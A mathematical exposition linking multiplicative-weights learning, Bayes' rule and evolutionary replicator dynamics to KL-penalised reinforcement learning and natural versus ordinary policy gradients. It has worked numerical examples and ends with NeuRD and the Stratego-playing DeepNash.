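The shared formula is also the solution to an optimisation problem, in which one wants a high average payoff but has to pay for moving away from the current shares. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Let q be the current shares and p any candidate for the new ones. The quantity to maximise is

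F(p) = Σ p(i) R(i) − (1/η) KL(p‖q)

Let p* be the result of one Hedge step, so that p*(i) = q(i) exp(ηR(i))/Z, where Z is the normaliser. Taking logarithms gives ηR(i) = ln(p*(i)/q(i)) + ln Z. Substituting this into F leaves

F(p) = (1/η) × (ln Z − KL(p‖p*))

Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = p*. The Hedge step therefore gives the best trade-off between payoff and movement.

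In the three-action example η is ln 2, so the penalty is the divergence computed with base-2 logarithms. Leaving the shares unchanged scores 0.4, the current mean reward. Moving everything to C gives a mean reward of 2 but a penalty of 3.32, for a score of −1.32. The shares 7/15, 4/15 and 4/15 give a mean reward of 0.8 and a penalty of about 0.215, for a score of 0.585, which is the highest possible.

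Bayes' rule fits the same form if the payoff of each hypothesis is the logarithm of its likelihood and η is 1. The posterior maximises F by best balancing agreement with the evidence against distance from the prior, and the maximum is the logarithm of P(E). For the discrete replicator equation, the payoff is the logarithm of fitness, and the maximum is the logarithm of mean fitness. Multiplying and renormalising gives the same result as maximising F, but this does not mean that a population calculates or seeks anything.

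Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a similar objective. The program maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence of the policy π from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

Σ π(a) R(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

This is F with π_ref as the starting distribution and β in place of 1/η, so the derivation above gives its optimum:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z

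A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and reward dominates as β shrinks. With the original three-action policy as the reference, a β of 1.44 (which is 1/ln 2) gives action probabilities of 7/15, 4/15 and 4/15, while a β of 0.5 gives about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71.

Multiplicative weights starts each update from the latest shares, so with fixed rewards, small steps add up until nearly all the weight is on the best option. In penalised reinforcement learning the reference policy is fixed, and the optimum keeps some probability on every response that policy can produce. Starting from the reference policy, a hundred Hedge steps with learning rate η reach the same distribution as the penalised optimum with β = 1/(100η).

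Korbak, Perez and Buckley gave this optimum a Bayesian interpretation in their 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(R/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. The formula for F shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). Training is therefore a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution a model can represent. Without the penalty, the objective is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the best-rewarded responses, however unlikely they were under the reference policy.

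The likelihood in this interpretation is not the probability of any observed data. Developers set its strength by choosing β, and halving β has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. The formula describes the best policy, which a real training run may fail to reach because the model cannot represent it or because training stops too early.

### What multiplicative weights guarantees

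So far the payoffs have been fixed, but multiplicative weights was designed for payoffs that can change in any way from round to round. Its guarantee bounds regret, which is how far the learner's total payoff falls short of what the best single option would have earned over the same rounds.

Suppose that there are n options, that every payoff lies between −1 and 1, and that η is at most 1. Each option starts with a weight of 1. After T rounds, the weight of option i is exp(η × its total payoff), and the sum of all the weights must be at least that large. In each round the sum grows by the average factor, which is at most exp(η × the learner's expected payoff + η²). Multiplying these factors together and taking logarithms gives

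learner's expected total ≥ total of option i − ηT − (ln n)/η

This is true for every option, including the one that turns out to be best. A learning rate of √(ln n / T) makes the shortfall at most 2√(T ln n). Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 210 with three options, or 0.021 per round, and about 0.074 per round with a million options. As the number of rounds grows, the average regret approaches zero, even if an opponent who knows the algorithm sets the payoffs.

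The guarantee only compares the learner with the best single option. If every option does badly, the learner does too, and a strategy that switches between options at the right moments may do far better than any single one. Small regret also does not mean that the weights converge.

Natural selection and Bayes' rule satisfy a similar inequality. If one multiplies the mean fitnesses of T successive generations, the denominators of the replicator equation cancel, leaving

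f̄₁ × f̄₂ × … × f̄_T = Σ (starting share of i) × (product of i's fitnesses)

The total growth of the population is therefore at least any type's starting share times that type's growth. A type that begins with a tenth of the population can outgrow it by a factor of ten at most. If the best type begins with that share, the population's average growth factor over 100 generations is at least 0.1^(1/100), or 97.7 per cent, of the best type's. Even if the environment varies so much that no type ever takes over, in the long run the population grows as fast as if it had consisted of the best type from the start. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, call this property virtual convergence. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a series of observations under the whole set of hypotheses is at least the prior of the best hypothesis times the probability of the observations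 under that hypothesis.

### Genes as players in a game

In *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues extended the correspondence to sexual reproduction. If organisms copy themselves exactly, whole genotypes (combinations of genes) compete, and the replicator equation applies directly. Sex breaks up these combinations every generation, so Chastain and colleagues treated each gene as a separate player whose actions are its alleles, the different versions of that gene. All the players receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the combination they form.

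Chastain and colleagues assumed weak selection, meaning that every genotype's fitness is close to one. If fitness is 1 + s × payoff, where s is small, then selection multiplies an allele's share by 1 + s × its average payoff and divides the result by the population's mean fitness. This is multiplicative weights with a learning rate of s. From the regret bound, they concluded that each gene in effect maximises its cumulative expected fitness plus the entropy of its alleles, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. They offered this as a partial explanation of why sex is so common despite its disadvantages.

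Meir and Parkes found a gap in this argument. The proof assumes that the alleles of different genes occur independently of each other, so that the share of a genotype is the product of the shares of its alleles. Even if that is true in one generation, it is usually false in the next. In one of their examples, gene A has three alleles with shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and gene B has two with shares of 0.4 and 0.6, all independent. Fitness depends on the combination:

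| | B's first allele | B's second allele |
|---|---|---|
| A's first allele | 1 | 0.5 |
| A's second allele | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| A's third allele | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The average fitnesses of A's alleles are 0.7 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5), 1.32 and 1, and the population mean is 1.005. Multiplicative weights correctly predicts new shares of 0.174, 0.328 and 0.497. But if selection comes before recombination (the mixing of the parents' genes) and recombination is free, the genotype with the first allele of both genes now has a share of 0.094. Independence would give 0.174 × 0.507, or 0.088, so an argument that assumes independence can't be repeated from one generation to the next.

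The correction makes the correspondence more general. If an allele's payoff is the average fitness of the individuals that actually carry it, its share follows multiplicative weights exactly, for any strength of selection, any rate of recombination and any starting population. If recombination comes before selection, the payoff is instead a mixture of this average and the average that assumes the genes are independent. But the result covers only the shares of single alleles. Calculating the next generation's payoffs still requires the genotype shares, which the allele shares alone do not determine. Meir and Parkes also show that a population can end up in a different place from a set of genes that each run the algorithm separately, even if both start from the same point.

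They also object to the claim about maximisation. If a population settles on a genotype that no change to a single gene would improve, each gene stops accumulating regret, so its average regret goes to zero even if other genotypes are much fitter. Vanishing regret therefore guarantees nothing about fitness beyond what convergence already implies. In their simulations, which used random fitness tables for two genes with eight and five alleles, most populations did not reach the fittest genotype.

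Edhan and colleagues proved that such populations always converge if fitness is fixed and each organism has one copy of every gene, even when genes tend to be inherited together. They may reach only a local optimum. For organisms with two copies of each gene, such as humans, convergence is not guaranteed when fitness depends on several genes.

### When fitness depends on the shares

In many biological settings, a type's fitness depends on the makeup of the population, which biologists call frequency-dependent fitness. The replicator equation allows for this, since f(i) can be a function of all the shares. In Bayes' rule, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are, so two statisticians with different priors use the same likelihoods for the same data. Harper therefore describes Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator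 equation. One can still call each generation's fitnesses likelihoods, as Akyıldız does, but they then depend on the prior, because two populations with different shares can have different fitnesses in the same environment.

In rock-paper-scissors, selection keeps changing the population without ever raising its mean fitness. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and players meet at random in a population where shares r, p and s play rock, paper and scissors. The average payoffs are s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rock averages −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so paper spreads. As paper becomes common, scissors begins to do better, and then rock does better as scissors becomes common. The mean payoff is always zero because every win is another player's loss.

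In continuous time, the shares repeat the same cycle for ever. Their growth rates, each a payoff minus the mean, always add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays at its starting value of 0.03. The points with that product form a closed loop, and the population moves round it. The product is highest, at 1/27 (about 0.037), when the shares are equal, so the population never reaches that point.

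Discrete steps behave differently. If each share is multiplied by 1 plus its payoff, the shares go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, and their product falls to 0.028. The population spirals outwards, away from equal shares. This contradicts a theorem in Avramopoulos's paper, which states that under this rule the population gets closer to equilibrium at every step in a class of games that, by the paper's definition, includes rock-paper-scissors. The paper also gives an example in which large steps make Hedge unstable. Traffic divides between two roads, one with a delay equal to its share of the traffic and the other with a delay of ten times its share. In continuous time, the traffic settles where the delays are equal, with 10/11 of it on the first road. With a learning rate of 5, Hedge can instead cycle through three different states, and a known theorem implies that chaotic behaviour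 is then possible too.

Mean fitness can even fall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25. After one step of the discrete replicator equation, a third of the population cooperates. Cooperators now earn 1 and defectors about 2.33, and the mean has fallen to about 1.89. With fitness as the trait, the Price equation separates the two causes:

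selection term: 0.5625 / 2.25 = 0.25

transmission term: 1/3 × (1 − 1.5) + 2/3 × (7/3 − 3) = −0.61

change in mean fitness: 0.25 − 0.61 = −0.36

Selection favours the type with the higher fitness, but as that type spreads, the fitness of both types falls. The rule that selection cannot lower mean fitness fails here because each type's fitness changes.

Frequency dependence does not always cause cycles or decline, and the penalty in reinforcement learning is an example. Suppose the fitness of a response is its penalised reward, R(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which falls as the response becomes more common. At the optimum, every response has the same fitness, so selection favours none of them. In the three-action example with β = 1.44, that fitness is 0.585 for A, B and C. If a policy followed the replicator equation with this fitness, its divergence from the optimum would shrink steadily. Harper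 proves more generally that, in continuous time, the divergence between a stable mix and the current population falls if the stable mix would earn more than the current population does. In rock-paper-scissors, equal shares earn exactly as much as the current population, so the divergence stays constant.

### Which games have a Bayesian interpretation?

Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, worked out when one can treat the strategies in a two-player game as hypotheses about the opponent. Each strategy must correspond to a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, and its payoff against an action must be the logarithm of that action's probability. One can first add the same number to every strategy's payoff against a given action, because this does not change the replicator equation. A strategy's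 average payoff is then the average log-likelihood of its hypothesis.

In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they do not. For that player, heads corresponds to the hypothesis that the opponent will show heads with probability 0.88, and tails to the equivalent hypothesis about tails. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such interpretation. Defection has a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the opponent does, so its hypothesis would have to give every possible action a higher probability than cooperation's hypothesis does. This is impossible because the probabilities each hypothesis gives to the actions must add up to one. Fitness has no such constraint, so one type can be fitter than another in every environment.

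This kind of dominance is the only obstacle for a player with two strategies, but there are others for a player with three or more. Suppose three strategies earn (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) against an opponent's three actions. None of them dominates another. But after conversion to probabilities, the average of the first two hypotheses would give more probability than the third hypothesis to the first two actions and the same probability to the last action, so the probabilities could not sum to one for all three hypotheses.

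The Bayesian interpretation works for rock-paper-scissors, where the strategy rock corresponds to the hypothesis that the opponent will show scissors with probability 0.67, rock with 0.24 and paper with 0.09. But in a game like this, the evidence comes from the population itself, so it changes whenever the strategies' shares do. This differs from ordinary Bayesian learning, and Shalizi's convergence results do not cover it because they assume data from a source that the learner's beliefs do not affect.

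Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a different fitness function, proposed by Ay and Erb in 2005, that has a Bayesian interpretation in every game. It weights payoffs by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities instead of the probabilities. Those logarithms are negative, so a strategy with higher payoffs against every action gets a lower score, and selection eliminates it. Populations therefore converge on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and on defection in the Harmony game, where cooperation is the better choice for everyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution against regarding the Bayesian version as better. It keeps the form of the replicator equation but changes what counts as fitness, so it does not show that ordinary selection in these games is Bayesian inference.

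## When does a policy gradient follow the replicator equation?

A policy gradient follows the replicator equation if it is the natural gradient and the policy can adjust the probability of each action separately. REINFORCE estimates the ordinary gradient instead, and language-model methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) build on it. The ordinary gradient also raises the average reward but takes a different path. The two paths can differ in which action gains the most probability, and even in whether the average value of a trait such as length rises or falls.

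### Two flows for one policy

Take a softmax policy with one logit per action, and write the advantage of action a as R(a) − J, where J is the average reward. If each logit changes at a rate v(a), the probabilities change at the rate

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × (v(a) − Σ π(b) v(b))

The quantity in brackets is the action's growth rate. The sum appears because the softmax divides by a total, so an action gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the logits do on average.

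The natural gradient moves each logit at a rate equal to the action's advantage. Advantages average to zero, so the sum disappears and the result is the replicator equation:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × (R(a) − J)

The ordinary gradient moves each logit at the rate π(a) × (R(a) − J), which gives

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × [π(a)(R(a) − J) − Σ π(b)²(R(b) − J)]

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set these two equations side by side and traced the weaknesses of the ordinary gradient to the extra factor π(a). In the three-action example, the flows compare as follows:

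| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Growth rate, natural gradient | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Growth rate, ordinary gradient | −0.124 | 0.276 | 0.316 |
| Change in probability, natural gradient | −0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Change in probability, ordinary gradient | −0.087 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The best action, C, gains the most probability under the natural gradient, while B gains the most under the ordinary gradient.

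The extra factor also matters when two actions are equally good. Under the replicator equation, two types with the same fitness keep the same ratio. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the ordinary gradient, the ratio between two options that share the highest reward keeps growing in favour of the one that started out more common. Suppose two actions each earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while a third earns 0 and has a probability of 0.1. Under the replicator equation, both good actions grow at a rate of 0.1. Under the ordinary gradient, the three growth rates are 0.024, −0.006 and −0.126, so the second action becomes less probable even though no other action earns more.

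An early derivation of the replicator equation from a learning rule came from economics. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) showed that a version of a learning model proposed in the 1950s by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller converges to replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. In a simple rule of this kind, the learner takes an action and moves its probability a small fraction of the remaining distance towards one. The fraction is proportional to the reward. The other probabilities shrink proportionally so that the total stays at one. Suppose the fraction is a tenth of the reward. If the learner takes C and receives 2, the probabilities of A, B and C change by −0.14, −0.04 and 0.18.

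Those changes are 0.2 times the score function of C, which is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). The rule therefore adds a multiple of reward times score to the probabilities, whereas REINFORCE adds it to the logits. Averaged over all three actions, reward times score is (−0.28, 0.12, 0.16), so the probabilities follow the replicator equation. The rule works only if the learner stores a separate probability for every action. A negative or very large reward could also push a probability below zero.

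### Measuring the length of a step

The direction of steepest ascent is the one that raises average reward the most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. The ordinary gradient uses the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. By that measure, adding 1 to the logit of A is as long a step as adding 1 to the logit of C, even though it changes the policy more.

The natural gradient instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old policy and the new one. For a small change δ in the parameters, this is approximately

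½ δᵀ F δ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the score function, and the superscript T denotes multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, derives the step δ that maximises the rise in average reward, approximately (∇J)ᵀδ, for a fixed value of this divergence. At the maximum, ∇J is proportional to Fδ, so the step is proportional to F⁻¹∇J.

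For a softmax policy with one logit per action, the diagonal entries of F are π(a)(1 − π(a)) and the others are −π(a)π(b). In the example, F is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| B | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the first row by the advantages gives

0.21 × (−0.4) + (−0.14) × 0.6 + (−0.07) × 1.6 = −0.28

The other two rows give 0.12 and 0.16, so multiplying the advantages by F gives the ordinary gradient. F has no inverse, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. The usual substitute, the Moore-Penrose inverse, gives logit velocities of −1, 0 and 1 instead of the advantages, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6. The two lists differ by 0.6 in every entry, so they change the probabilities in the same way.

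Evolutionary game theory has its own name for this way of measuring distance, Shahshahani's metric. It divides the square of each change in probability by the probability itself and adds up the results:

squared length = Σ (change in π(a))² / π(a)

Moving 0.01 of probability from A to B has a squared length of about 0.00064, while moving it from A to C has a squared length of about 0.00114, because C is rarer than B. Jaćimović shows that the metric is the Fisher information matrix when the parameters are the probabilities themselves. Biologists and statisticians therefore measure the distance between two nearby populations, or two nearby policies, in the same way.

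When the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the ordinary gradient gives another flow, which Harper and Safyan (2020) call the projection dynamic in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*. Each type's share changes at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the unweighted average fitness of all types. In the example, the probabilities of A, B and C would change at rates of −1, 0 and 1. B would not grow despite its positive advantage, and a type with a share of zero could start to grow, which the replicator equation does not allow. The ordinary gradient's flow therefore depends on whether the parameters are logits or probabilities, while the natural gradient gives the replicator equation in both cases.

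### Fisher's theorem and the change in any trait

Under the replicator equation, the average reward rises at the rate

Σ R(a) π(a) (R(a) − J) = Var(R)

In biology this is R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in the form that Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, use: if fitnesses are fixed, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness. In the example the variance is

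0.7 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 2.56 = 0.44

Under the ordinary gradient, the rate is the sum of the gradient's squared entries, about 0.118. Neither rate can be negative, so small steps of either kind never lower the average reward.

The gap between 0.44 and 0.118 overstates the difference at this point, because a learning rate 3.7 times as large would close it. A fairer comparison moves the policy equally far with both gradients, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The ordinary gradient then achieves 94 per cent of the natural gradient's rise. The two gradients differ more in which actions gain probability and in what happens when an action becomes rare.

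For any trait z whose value for each action is fixed, the change in its mean follows from two covariances that earlier derivations supplied. The gradient of the average reward is Cov(s, R), and the gradient of the mean trait is Cov(z, s). If the parameters move at a rate M Cov(s, R), then

rate of change of E[z] = Cov(z, s)ᵀ M Cov(s, R)

M is the identity matrix for the ordinary gradient, which leaves Cov(s, R) as it is, and F⁻¹ for the natural gradient. With one logit per action, the formula simplifies to

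natural gradient: Σ π(a) (z(a) − E[z]) (R(a) − J) = Cov(z, R)

ordinary gradient: Σ π(a)² (z(a) − E[z]) (R(a) − J)

The natural gradient therefore reproduces the selection term of the Price equation, with reward as the growth rate. The ordinary gradient weights each action by the square of its probability.

This explains the earlier case in which the responses A, B and C were 20, 10 and 30 words long and training shortened the average response even though longer responses tended to earn more. The contributions of the three responses to the change in mean length are:

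| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | −0.28 | −1.08 | 1.76 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.196 | −0.216 | 0.176 | −0.236 |

Squaring the probabilities reduces C's contribution to a tenth of its value, B's to a fifth and A's to seven tenths, so the long, well-rewarded response no longer outweighs the other two. This reversal cannot happen under the natural gradient in a policy with one logit per action, because the change in the mean trait always has the same sign as the trait's covariance with reward.

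### Policies with fewer parameters than actions

Few real policies have a separate parameter for every action. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, showed what the natural gradient does in the general case. Suppose one tries to predict the advantages of the actions with a weighted sum of the entries of their score functions. The weights with the smallest mean squared error are exactly the entries of the natural gradient, F⁻¹Cov(s, R). Kakade also showed that a small step of size η multiplies the probability of each action by about

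1 + η × predicted advantage

This is a replicator step in which the predicted advantage replaces the actual one. The mean of a trait therefore changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the predicted advantage. This rate equals Cov(z, R) if either the advantages or the trait's deviations from its mean are linear combinations of the scores. The second condition is sufficient because the least-squares error is uncorrelated with every score, and therefore with the trait.

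The policy with a single parameter that favours longer responses shows both possibilities. Its responses A, B and C are 10, 30 and 20 words long, the variance of length is 65 and the covariance of length with reward is 4. The natural gradient moves the parameter at a rate of 4/65, so mean length rises at 4 words per unit of time, the same rate as under selection. The two rates would still match if length were measured in tens of words. But the growth rates of A, B and C are about −0.31, 0.92 and 0.31, whereas selection would give −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6. The average reward rises at about 0.25, compared with 0.44 under selection.

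*Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) proves that no change to the parameters follows the replicator equation more closely than the natural gradient. It measures closeness by the natural deviation, which is half the mean squared difference between the policy's growth rates and those the replicator equation requires, weighted by the current probabilities. The theorem applies to any family of distributions that depends smoothly on its parameters. In the one-parameter example, the natural deviation is about 0.097, and the natural gradient accounts for 56 per cent of the variance in the growth rates that selection would produce.

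Raab and colleagues illustrate the result with a journey from Rome to Chicago. The straight line between the two cities passes through the Earth and corresponds to the replicator equation. A traveller has to stay on the surface, which corresponds to the policies that the parameters can express. The closest direction the traveller can take is north-west, along the shortest route over the globe, which corresponds to the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient corresponds to the direct route on a flat map, which runs nearly due west because the cities have similar latitudes.

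The fit is the best available for the current policy at each instant, but over many steps the policy may still drift far from the path of a population that follows the replicator equation without restriction. One difference is that a population cannot recover a type it has lost, while a policy with few parameters can make an almost extinct action common again as a side effect of favouring similar ones. This happens because actions share parameters, which can also do harm by changing behaviour whose reward was never measured.

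The fit can be exact even with few parameters. Suppose a trait has a normal distribution with a variance of 4, and fitness rises by 3 for each unit of the trait. Selection moves the mean at a rate of 3 × 4 = 12 and the distribution stays normal, so the mean and the variance describe the population completely. The natural gradient also gives a rate of 12, while the ordinary gradient with respect to the mean gives 3. Otwinowski and LaMont derive the general version, in which the covariance matrix of the traits multiplies the slope of mean fitness.

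Kakade tested the natural gradient on problems in which actions also determine the learner's next situation, or state. The advantage of an action then includes its effect on later rewards, and each state has its own distribution over actions. In one problem, the learner chooses in each of two states whether to stay or move. Staying earns a reward of 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the best policy is to go to the second state and stay. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by the time the policy spends there, and the policy initially spent 80 per cent of its time in the first state. As the learner learned to stay there, it visited the second state less often, which further slowed learning in the second state. Average reward stalled near 1, and the share of time spent in the second state fell as low as one ten-millionth before the policy recovered.

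The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster, although the ordinary gradient raised the average reward faster at the very start. With a separate logit for each action in each state, the natural gradient removes the weighting by visits, so every state's actions follow the replicator equation at the same speed. Kakade calculated both gradients exactly in this problem, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of estimating them from samples. In Tetris, where sampling was necessary, the natural gradient was again far better, although the ordinary gradient eventually caught up in a version with half the usual height.

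### Rare actions after rewards change

The extra factor of π(a) has its largest effect on a good action that has become rare. Suppose a policy has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the better one has probability p. Then

natural gradient: dp/dt = p(1 − p)

ordinary gradient: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

Solving these equations gives the time that the better action needs to reach a probability of one half, at a learning rate of 1:

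| Starting probability | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 500,013 |

The time grows with the logarithm of 1/p under the natural gradient and almost in proportion to 1/p under the ordinary gradient. No single learning rate can make the two columns match, because their ratio depends on the starting probability.

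The ordinary gradient does not always recover more slowly from a change in rewards, because it also makes bad actions rare more slowly. If a policy with two actions trains for 1,000 units of time and the rewards then swap, both flows retrace their paths and take another 1,000 units to return to their starting points. The ordinary gradient does recover more slowly if the good action was already rare for another reason, or if there are more than two actions.

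Hennes and colleagues constructed a small example of the second kind using repeated Matching Pennies, in which the learner wins by matching the opponent's coin. The opponent plays heads in the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails in the rest, so always playing tails would earn 20 points over 100 rounds. Hedge, which is the natural gradient applied to a table of logits, needs about 40 rounds after the switch to undo what it learned in the first 40, and then earns about 20 points in the last 20 rounds. Its regret stays almost constant as the game gets longer, while the ordinary gradient's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

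Adding a third action that always loses makes the ordinary gradient's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with the best learning rate for each length of game. While the opponent plays heads, both rare actions keep the average reward below that of heads, which raises the logit of heads. After the opponent switches to tails, heads and the losing action earn the same, so only the small probability of tails drives change. In a long game, the ordinary gradient needs about one and a half times as long to return to tails as it spent learning heads. The second phase is one and a half times as long as the first, so the game is nearly over by then. Hedge handles the extra action like any other losing action and recovers as before.

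### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Calculating the full natural gradient means inverting the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter and is expensive to invert for a large neural network. Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD, is the cheaper method that Hennes and colleagues proposed. A network with parameters θ calculates a logit y(a) for each action, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If one sums over all actions instead of sampling, the two updates are

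ordinary gradient: change in θ = η Σ (R(a) − J) ∇π(a)

NeuRD: change in θ = η Σ (R(a) − J) ∇y(a)

NeuRD only replaces the gradient of the probability with the gradient of the logit, a one-line change in code. This removes the factor π(a) that the softmax introduces. With a separate logit for every action, NeuRD is identical to Hedge. In a network, it applies the natural gradient to the softmax layer and the ordinary gradient to everything before it, so in general it is not the best fit that Raab and colleagues describe.

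Hennes and colleagues also proved that an ordinary policy-gradient step is an incomplete replicator step. Suppose we treat the probabilities that a small replicator step would produce as a target. A single gradient step that reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target and the policy is exactly an ordinary policy-gradient step. With one logit per action, the policy would eventually reach the target if we repeated such steps and kept the target fixed. The ordinary method instead sets a new target after each step, so the probabilities of unlikely actions move only a small part of the way to each target.

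A drawback of NeuRD is that logits can grow without limit in magnitude, because the logit of an action with a negative advantage doesn't fall more slowly as the action becomes rarer. Hennes and colleagues therefore stopped changing a logit once it passed a threshold. This also limits how rare an action can become, which helps the policy recover if rewards change.

Their tests used games in which the players learn at the same time, so the rewards of each player's actions change with the other's policy. They added up how much each player could gain by switching alone to its best reply. This total is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching alone. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the payoff for a particular win was 20 for 1,000 iterations, 0 for the next 1,000 and 20 again for the last 1,000. NeuRD's average policy moved closer to equilibrium in all three periods,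 while the ordinary gradient's average policy stopped improving.

Hennes and colleagues then trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. The games had 12, 936 and 2,124 distinguishable situations, and each method started from 40 different random networks. To make the task harder, in some runs they reversed the sign of all the rewards about every 333,000 iterations without resetting the networks. NeuRD approached equilibrium faster and finished closer to it in all three games. It was also less sensitive to the strength of an added term that discourages the policy from settling on a single action.

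In practice a program rarely knows the advantage of every action and has to sample, which weakens the case for NeuRD. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that sampling makes NeuRD's updates more variable. To estimate a sum over all actions from one sampled action, the program has to divide by that action's probability. In the ordinary gradient this division cancels the factor π(a), but NeuRD has no such factor. In the three-action example, C has an advantage of 1.6 and the policy takes it one time in ten, so an unbiased NeuRD estimate has to add 16 to C's logit when C is sampled. The ordinary gradient adds 1.44. If C had the same advantage but a probability of 0.001, NeuRD would have to add 1,600.

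Morrill and colleagues reduced the variance by adding a constant to the probability before dividing by it, capping the sum at 1. A constant of zero gives NeuRD, and a constant of 1 gives an update close to the ordinary gradient. They compared 20 runs of 300,000 steps on two single-learner tasks. In a game of catching a falling ball, NeuRD was less reliable with a constant of zero, and it nearly matched the ordinary gradient with a constant of 1. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it did substantially worse than the ordinary gradient whatever the constant. All the runs used the learning rate that suited the ordinary gradient best, and neither task had changing rewards, where NeuRD should have an advantage. The results suggest that following the replicator equation more closely brings little benefit when the environment is stable.

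### Replicator dynamics in Stratego

In games, where fitness depends on the shares, Harper and Safyan point out that the replicator equation is not always the gradient of a function. A player can still calculate the natural gradient of its own reward against the opponent's current policy, and this gives the replicator equation at that moment. But as both players learn, their policies may cycle forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. In two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the average policy over time converges to equilibrium. This average is hard to store in a large neural network, because averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their policies.

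DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, avoids the cycles by changing the rewards. Stratego is a board game in which each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash's training method, which repeats three steps. The first step adds a penalty that lowers a player's reward for actions that have become more common than in a fixed reference policy, and raises the opponent's reward by the same amount. In the second step, the players learn by replicator dynamics, which settle at a single point because of the penalty. In the third, that point becomes the new reference policy.

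Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on Matching Pennies, where at equilibrium both players show heads half the time. Both reference policies start with a 0.999 probability of heads. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the players settle at probabilities of 0.896 and 0.263, which are closer to the equilibrium. Solving for the next two rounds gives about 0.47 and 0.39, then 0.48 and 0.50. In simple games of this kind, the sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty.

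For Stratego itself, Perolat and colleagues used a deep neural network and replaced exact replicator dynamics with the NeuRD update. In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on Gravon, an online games platform, and won 42 of them. It ranked third both for 2022 and for all time, and it won over 97 per cent of its games against existing Stratego programs. The system also relied on the penalty and on filters that removed very unlikely moves, so the match results alone do not show how much the replicator-style update contributed.

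Later systems have succeeded with other combinations. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, which also learns Stratego by playing against itself. Its training, which cost a few thousand dollars, starts with strong penalties and large updates, then reduces both. A search improves each move during play.

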